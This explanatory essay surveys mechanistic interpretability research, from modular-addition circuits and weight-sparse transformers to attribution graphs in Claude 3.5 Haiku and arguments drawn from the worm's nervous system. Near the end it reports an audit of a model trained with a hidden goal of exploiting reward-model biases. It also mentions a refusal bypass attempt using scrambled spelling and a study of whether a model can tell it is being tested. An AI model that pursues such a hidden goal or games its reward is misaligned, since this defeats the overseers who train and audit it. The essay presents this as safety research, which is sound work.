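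The output layer reads the neurons' activity along ten directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss, while removing only that activity made the network do worse than random guessing. These ablations are more informative than the ones on the microprocessor because the researchers already had a hypothesis about what each part computed, and it correctly predicted which removals would matter.

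The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand why the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly during training. Most of the circuit for adding angles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while that accuracy was still low. It jumped later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would have missed the gradual change. But the researchers needed a lot of manual work to find it, and their measures apply only to small networks on this kind of task.

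### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design could change the algorithm it learned. The algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply values for *a* by values for *b*, which attention can do. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another with fixed attention, which could only add the two representations. Both learned to add modulo 59.

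According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with fixed attention used an algorithm they call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 and 2 + 1 both give 3. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225°, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 2 and 1 lies at 45°, 0.97 of the way out. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and every possible answer has its own such line. To treat both sides alike, the network needs something like an absolute value, which two ordinary neurons can compute by keeping the positive parts of *x* and −*x*.

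The two algorithms predict different scores for the correct answer. With the Clock, the score is the same for 2 + 1 and 10 + 5, but with the Pizza it falls as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, from 0.97 for 2 + 1 to 0.26 for 10 + 5. The Pizza also cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, because both midpoints lie at the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

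For single circles in this network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the scores and the Pizza formula for about 99%. Someone who had tried only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a good approximation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) similarly reports that functions based on either algorithm account for 81% of the variation in artificial data generated by the other. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless the researchers have also tested rival algorithms.

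McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the rival accounts describe versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

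Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar way. Because 113 is prime, the groups are only approximate, each made up of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours at frequency 14, which barely distinguishes them, but are almost opposite each other at frequency 35. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in several kinds of network with up to four layers.

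This account covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza, but gives less detail about how any one of them works. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. A simple network with one hidden layer uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, but adding a second hidden layer or a trainable representation of the inputs reduces this to a handful. This reduction is among the things they say they cannot explain, as is the number of neurons each frequency needs.

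Some of the same researchers have since questioned whether the Clock occurs in trained networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took the two types of network that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined all the neurons for one frequency together. In both types, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc expected of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, their comparison covers only an intermediate step. Zhong and colleagues had found that the outputs of the two types depended very differently on the distance between *a* and *b*, so the networks may share a representation but process it differently afterwards.

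Much of the original explanation survives these disputes. The networks place numbers on circles and combine a few frequencies to pick out the answer. Researchers disagree mainly about how the networks add the two angles, and about whether two methods of doing so count as the same algorithm. The first disagreement is easier to settle than the choice among thousands of labelled circuits for XOR, because the Clock and the Pizza predict different scores. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a neuron's random starting weights determine which of these frequencies it learns.

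### Language models with most weights set to zero

Language has no formula like the one for modular addition, and neurons in ordinary language models often respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the components easier to understand by limiting their connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

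They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a search procedure removed as many nodes as possible while keeping performance above a set standard. A node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and they removed one by fixing its activity at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ones with few or no zero weights) that performed equally well overall.

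One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could describe every step. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer then copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the end of the string. The head's output is a weighted average over the positions *j* in the text:

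output = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ = e^(*qk*ⱼ) / Σₘ e^(*qk*ₘ)

The first neuron supplies the key *k*, which determines how much a position counts, and the second supplies the value *v* to copy. The query *q* is a positive constant at the end of the string. Suppose *q* is 1, and *k* is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other ten positions. The opening mark gets 94% of the weight. If *v* is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the output is 0.94 or −0.94, and its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

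Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. For example, two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets among 20 symbols also average 0.1, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's success on the original task.

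The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine it uses, while those of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. They needed about a day of work to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they explained the third only in part.

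Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best language models. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models improve this trade-off. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with added layers that translate activity between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to choose the other type. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

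### Whether the model uses the circuit

As with the circuits for XOR, a circuit that works on its own may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. This circuit was right more than 95% of the time and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she".

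In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits must have been using the shortcut, while the full model mostly did something else.

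The search is a kind of training, so like the sphinx's decoder it can create a solution that was not there before. Drori concludes that this procedure is flawed, but not that sparse training is. Drori also removed nodes by setting their activity to zero, which gave smaller but perhaps less accurate circuits than setting it to its average. One commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which someone trying to make the circuit fail chooses which nodes outside it to remove. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has passed a different kind of test, since they used it to correctly predict a mistake by the full model.

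Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task by testing individual weights across ordinary text. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where it applied. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. A good rule should also recover little of the effect if they restore the weight everywhere else instead. They counted a weight as explained only if its rule reliably passed on new text:

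| Model | Nonzero weights explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, but most of their nonzero weights still have no explanation. Some may have a role that these rules could not express, because the rules mostly described one word fragment or its immediate neighbours. Even a successful rule describes only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. For example, one weight matters mainly at the words "import" and "from".

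Setting weights to zero after training may not have the same benefits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a trained image model made its circuits slightly larger. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extends the study of sparse training to larger models, with about 416 million parameters, that predict steps in mathematical proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, so they are much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

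### The worm's wiring in a rover and a car

Networks that engineers have based on the worm's tap circuit have far fewer units. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, kept the circuit's wiring, with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, and searched for new connection strengths and electrical properties to suit it to other tasks. One version parked a wheeled robot, and its neurons had different roles than in the worm. For example, AVA, which drives backward crawling in the worm, helped the robot turn right and move forward.

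The worm's wiring did better than random wiring on three simulated tasks. In balancing a pole, for example, it averaged 866, compared with 138 for ten random circuits of the same size. But the random circuits were less careful controls than the rewired fly networks, which preserved each neuron's number of connections. Some of the random circuits may have scored badly just because they had poor routes from the sensors to the motors.

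Hasani and colleagues interpreted the parking network by comparing each neuron's activity with that of the motor neurons. They called a neuron a positive contributor to right turns if its activity mostly rose and fell with that of the right-turn motor neuron. AVM, AVD and AVA were positive contributors, PVD, PLM and PVC were negative ones, and DVA and AVB switched between the two. These comparisons describe what the neurons do during parking but do not show that they cause the turns, just as PVM's response to touch does not show that it causes the worm's escape. Hasani and colleagues report no ablations of the robot's neurons.

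*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a later network of this kind, which keeps a car in its lane with 19 control neurons. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified" and that this would be impossible in larger deep learning models. But the 19 neurons receive 32 features that a conventional deep network extracts from the camera image, so even a complete account of these neurons would leave out how the system recognises the road.

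These networks have few enough neurons to test thoroughly. A computer could simulate removing every possible combination of neurons, of which there are 2,048 in the 11-neuron network and 524,288 in the 19-neuron one. Researchers could then check whether each neuron's supposed role predicts what happens without it, including on unfamiliar roads. Until someone does this, the networks are easy to inspect but not explained as well as the network that adds modulo 113.

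The adding network was easier to explain despite its 512 neurons, partly because the task has a short mathematical description and the researchers recognised the trigonometry in the weights. They could summarise hundreds of neurons with a few formulas. There is no ready-made formula for parking or steering, or for most of what language models do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, complete access would not be enough to explain them.

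## Large language models: tracing an answer through features

Gao and colleagues made their models easier to explain by training them with very few connections, but the models behind popular chatbots have no such restriction. To explain one of these, researchers first have to decide what its components are. Since about 2023, many have used features rather than neurons, which are the obvious choice and the components used for the worm. A feature is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers have used features to trace how a commercial model reached particular answers. They have had less success in explaining whole abilities, and nobody has used features to show that a model will never do some particular thing.

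### Three features in two neurons

The ordinary neurons in a language model sit in layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which alternate with attention layers. Many of these neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that when Anthropic studied a small language model in 2023, the person rating its neurons could not form any hypothesis about the typical one. Ablating a polysemantic neuron may disturb several abilities at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

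The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can space the features' directions evenly around a circle, 120° apart:

**a** = (1, 0), **b** = (−0.5, 0.87), **c** = (−0.5, −0.87)

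To read how active a feature is, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' activity by the feature's direction and adds the results:

| Active features | First neuron | Second neuron | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

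If the later layer turns negative readings into zero, it can identify any feature that is active alone. When A and B are active together, they interfere, and each appears at half its strength. When all three are active, the readings are the same as when none is. But if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more coincide only about 0.03% of the time, so the network gains a third feature with few such errors.

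The first neuron's activity changes no matter which feature is active, so the neuron looks polysemantic even though each feature has a clear meaning. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of such neurons. For instance, three features in a three-neuron layer could have directions at right angles to each other that do not line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the layer has as many neurons as features.

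### Building a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover a layer's features, though it can find describable features even in a random network. It also describes activity at only one place in the model. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can substitute it for the layer and trace how features affect one another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build what they call a replacement model. In simplified form, each feature *k* reads the input **x** along one direction and writes to the output along another:

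*a*ₖ = *f*(**e**ₖ · **x**)

**ŷ** = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**d**ₘ

The function *f* sets weak responses to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. In the new version, a feature reads at one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. This avoids long chains of features that repeat the same signal from layer to layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the new version needed features only in the first layer. The shorter account may be less accurate, though, because it hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across layers in the longer one.

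The replacement is imperfect. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word fragment as the original about half the time, on prompts selected to leave out the easiest predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each word fragment. The normalised error was 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy.

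To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error node", which affects the result but is itself unexplained. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier position in the text. The two models' outputs then match exactly, but only because the researchers have filled in the differences, so the match is not evidence that the models work alike.

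With these parts fixed, the direct effects between features become linear. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. If a feature for Dallas has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for Texas, it contributes 1.2. Adding up all such contributions, including those from error nodes, gives the Texas feature's total input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

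### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have associated Dallas directly with Austin.

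The researchers grouped related features by hand and found both routes in the graph. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The direct route, a connection from Dallas to Austin, also contributed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing the activity of the same groups of features in Claude itself:

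| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features barely change |
| Suppress naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | The model answers Sacramento |

The last test is the most convincing because the California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland, and inserting them produced "Sacramento", the answer that the two-step account predicts. If the model had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, inserting them should not have changed the answer.

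Some of the effects on other features are weaker evidence than they seem. The method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer while making the change, so some direct effects within those layers automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even there they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure of a quarter would probably differ for other prompts, so it does not measure how much of the model researchers understand.

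Sometimes the error nodes hide an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

The graphs also do not explain attention. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed information arriving from option B but not why the model attended to that option, which is the most important thing to explain. Separate experiments found features that seemed to mark the correct option, but the researchers had to guess at much of the rest.

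A few months later, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) extended the method by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features. For the individual project *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal trained transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The original attribution graphs are therefore no longer the best available account of attention, though replacing more of a model creates more places for errors.

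Another difficulty is that a feature may matter because it is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why the "unable to answer" features are off, but the graph normally shows only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing questions about Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

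Even a good graph can be hard to read because it can have millions of connections, so researchers remove those that contribute least. A completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors or deleted nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and cutting it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew with each further layer, so an account of one step is more reliable than an account of a long chain of steps.

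### When other components take over

Lindsey and colleagues often gave features negative values instead of just removing them. This stronger intervention can make up for parts of a signal that the features fail to capture, but it may also put the model in a state it would never normally reach.

Researchers can underestimate a component's importance with any of these methods if another component does the same job. In the Dallas example, the model reaches "Austin" by a direct route as well as through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

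Removing one component can also make another more active. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 in 2022 while studying sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

Suppose the main head adds 3 to the score for "Mary". A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 2 when the main head is removed. Removing the main head then lowers the score by only 1, although it was supplying all 3. Removing only the backup has no effect. An experimenter would see the full loss of 3 only by removing both.

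The score may also recover simply because a feature that was lowering it switches off. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that become active just before a likely word and make it less likely. They are unsure what these features do, but suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Suppose such a feature subtracts 1 from the score for "Austin" whenever the model strongly favours that word. Removing a component that supports "Austin" may then also stop the subtraction. The score would fall by less than the lost support, even though no other component had taken over the removed one's role.

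Researchers can detect compensation by recording the other components during an ablation, or by holding them at their original values. Both are easy in an artificial network.

### From one sum to addition in general

The Dallas graph explains only one answer, and Claude might rely more on direct associations for other cities. Ameisen and colleagues got closer to explaining a general ability when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

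For 36 + 59, the graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One route combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Another estimates that the sum is around 92. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer.

The model needs intermediate features to do this, for a mathematical reason. Before a feature's nonlinear function applies, its input from the two numbers is just a sum, *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*). Suppose that a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because both equal 5. Since

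[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

and both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A single step cannot produce a feature for "the sum is 5". The model first uses features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", and later features combine these.

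When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it kept the approximate size and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account seems to describe the separate routes correctly but not to fully capture what happens when one is damaged.

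They then examined features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections made sense, and they matched a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This is much better evidence of how the model adds than a single graph. One could test the explanation further by using it to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues could check every sum, which also exposed mistakes. They had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5 when they judged it only from examples of ordinary text. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list every case. Even a simple idea may not have one feature that represents it. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

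Connections that hold across prompts are harder to find outside a narrow task like addition. Ameisen and colleagues compare the full set of connections between features to a connectome. As in the worm, many of the connections have no apparent effect. Two features can have a strong calculated connection but never be active on the same text. The researchers can filter out such connections by giving more weight to pairs that are active together. But this also discards connections through which one feature always keeps another inactive, and these can be important.

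### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If features are good components, they should also be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not encountered in training. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe calculates

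score = **w** · **x** + *b*

from a layer's activity **x**, with weights **w** learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. It does not try to divide the activity into meaningful features.

The linear probes did better and took little compute to use. Scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models had been one of the team's two main goals, but after this and related results the team made fundamental research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of classification tasks. In a post about the study, they write that the autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, but that the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

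These results suggest that autoencoders lose some of the model's information about harmful intent or spread it across many features. If a few features captured all of it, a detector built on them should have done about as well as a probe. But a probe that detects harmful intent does not explain how the model recognises it or what the model does next. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against using features to trace an answer.

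In December 2025 the DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed its strategy more broadly, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and led the study of modular addition, gave an example in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, adding a direction to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods.

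*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, rejects claims that the ambitious programme is dead. It argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening in a model.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

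Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that researchers misread the early examples of superposition. Apparently unrelated responses often have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak responses one includes.

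Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each word fragment through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them:

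| Test of the descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a neuron responds to a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replacing a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |

The second result is more impressive because a description can repair the damage only if it predicts how strongly the neuron responds from one word fragment to the next. Even a vague description might pass the first test, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

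Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

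A model may still need too many neurons at once for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each word fragment to limit the rise in loss to 2.9% in each model. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is legible, an explanation must therefore also show how thousands of them interact.

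Both sides may be partly right about superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that there is more need to compress information in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could explain the MLPs by their neurons but might still need features to describe what passes between layers.

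Working with neurons has a clear advantage over using the attribution graphs because the neurons are part of the original model. Researchers do not have to worry that a replacement model uses a different mechanism. They would still have to decide which weak activations to ignore, and a small average rise in loss could hide serious damage to a rare ability.

### Ruling out a behaviour

To show that a model will not do something, researchers would need to know every way the model could produce the behaviour, on every input that might trigger it. Suppose they fully explained the answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts and found no sign of it. They could be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of answers to similar prompts, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But they would have learned almost nothing about a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts, or only on kinds of prompts they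 had not sampled.

Lindsey and colleagues' study of a model with a hidden goal illustrates the problem. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation.

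Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The features clearly help to cause the behaviour, but suppressing them did not eliminate it. The same model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, and the strongest routes to that answer did not go through the bias features. An auditor who had found only the bias features might wrongly conclude that they accounted for everything the training had done. Lindsey and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing the hidden goal.

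Nanda said in an interview that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". He thinks partial understanding is already useful for safety.

Anthropic's team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of models in terms of their components and interactions, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss something important. The team also has to investigate real incidents to find out what led a model to take a particular action.

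Some newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, do not try to trace a whole circuit. The lens reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, using an average of how small changes in activity affect later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Such a tool might show that a model represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". Researchers would still need an intervention, such as the swap with California, to find out whether the answer depended on that representation.

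## The arguments from the worm to AI, tested

Researchers have explained how the worm responds to touch and how a language model produces some of its answers, but they have not explained the whole worm or the whole model. The history of worm research is a guide to AI only if the same obstacles prevent a full explanation of both.

Few people seem to have argued directly from the worm to the interpretability of AI. People have more often used the worm to measure progress toward whole-brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a brain on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a post about the lack of progress on the worm, describes a 2011 review that used the worm for this purpose because the human brain is too large for anyone to judge how close researchers are to emulating it.

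Posting as Davidad, David Dalrymple, who tried to simulate the worm, expressed little confidence that techniques for understanding it would transfer to interpreting an AI's decisions or motives. But Dalrymple found the possibility plausible enough to call such work "weakly good for AI safety", since it might help with interpretability long before it made AI more capable.

The main general arguments against bottom-up interpretation rely on examples other than the worm, such as the weather, ecosystems and the human brain. The worm is still useful for testing these arguments, because we know in some detail where explanations of it have succeeded and failed.

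### The argument from size

Someone who argues from the worm's size might reason as follows:

1. Biologists have mapped all 302 of the worm's neurons but still do not understand the worm.
2. The more parts a network has, the harder it is to understand.
3. A large language model has vastly more parts than the worm.

So nobody will understand a large language model by studying its parts.

The Transmitter's *Not playing around* estimates that a language model with 70 billion parameters has about 10 million times as many connections as the worm. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in complexity, because living neurons also have adjustable thresholds and signalling speeds.

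But biologists' map of the worm's nervous system, its connectome, doesn't give the values of the weights. As *Visualizing Weights* points out, a connectome shows only which weights are not zero. For example, an artificial neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND. Changing the second weight to −1 and the bias to 0 makes it detect "the first input but not the second" without changing the connectome.

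A map of which neurons connect would be almost useless for many artificial networks. Each neuron in a layer usually connects to every neuron in the next, so a trained network has the same connectome as one with random weights. The worm's map is more informative because most pairs of its neurons have no direct connection. Even so, reviewers of the sphinx study thought Brunton and colleagues had overstated how complete connectomes are.

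The claim that biologists do not understand the worm is also too simple. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes considers it feasible to explain how a nervous system produces some identifiable set of behaviours, but not to explain every way in which it helps the animal survive and reproduce. A property of a worm neuron might be a side effect of something else, or it might help in a situation that arises once in five generations, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out which.

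Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm, because we know which abilities we want to explain. He was writing about how to build AI, but his reasoning also applies to interpreting it. Biologists have explained how the worm responds to touch, so its history is much less discouraging for explaining one specified behaviour of a model than for giving a complete account of everything the model might do.

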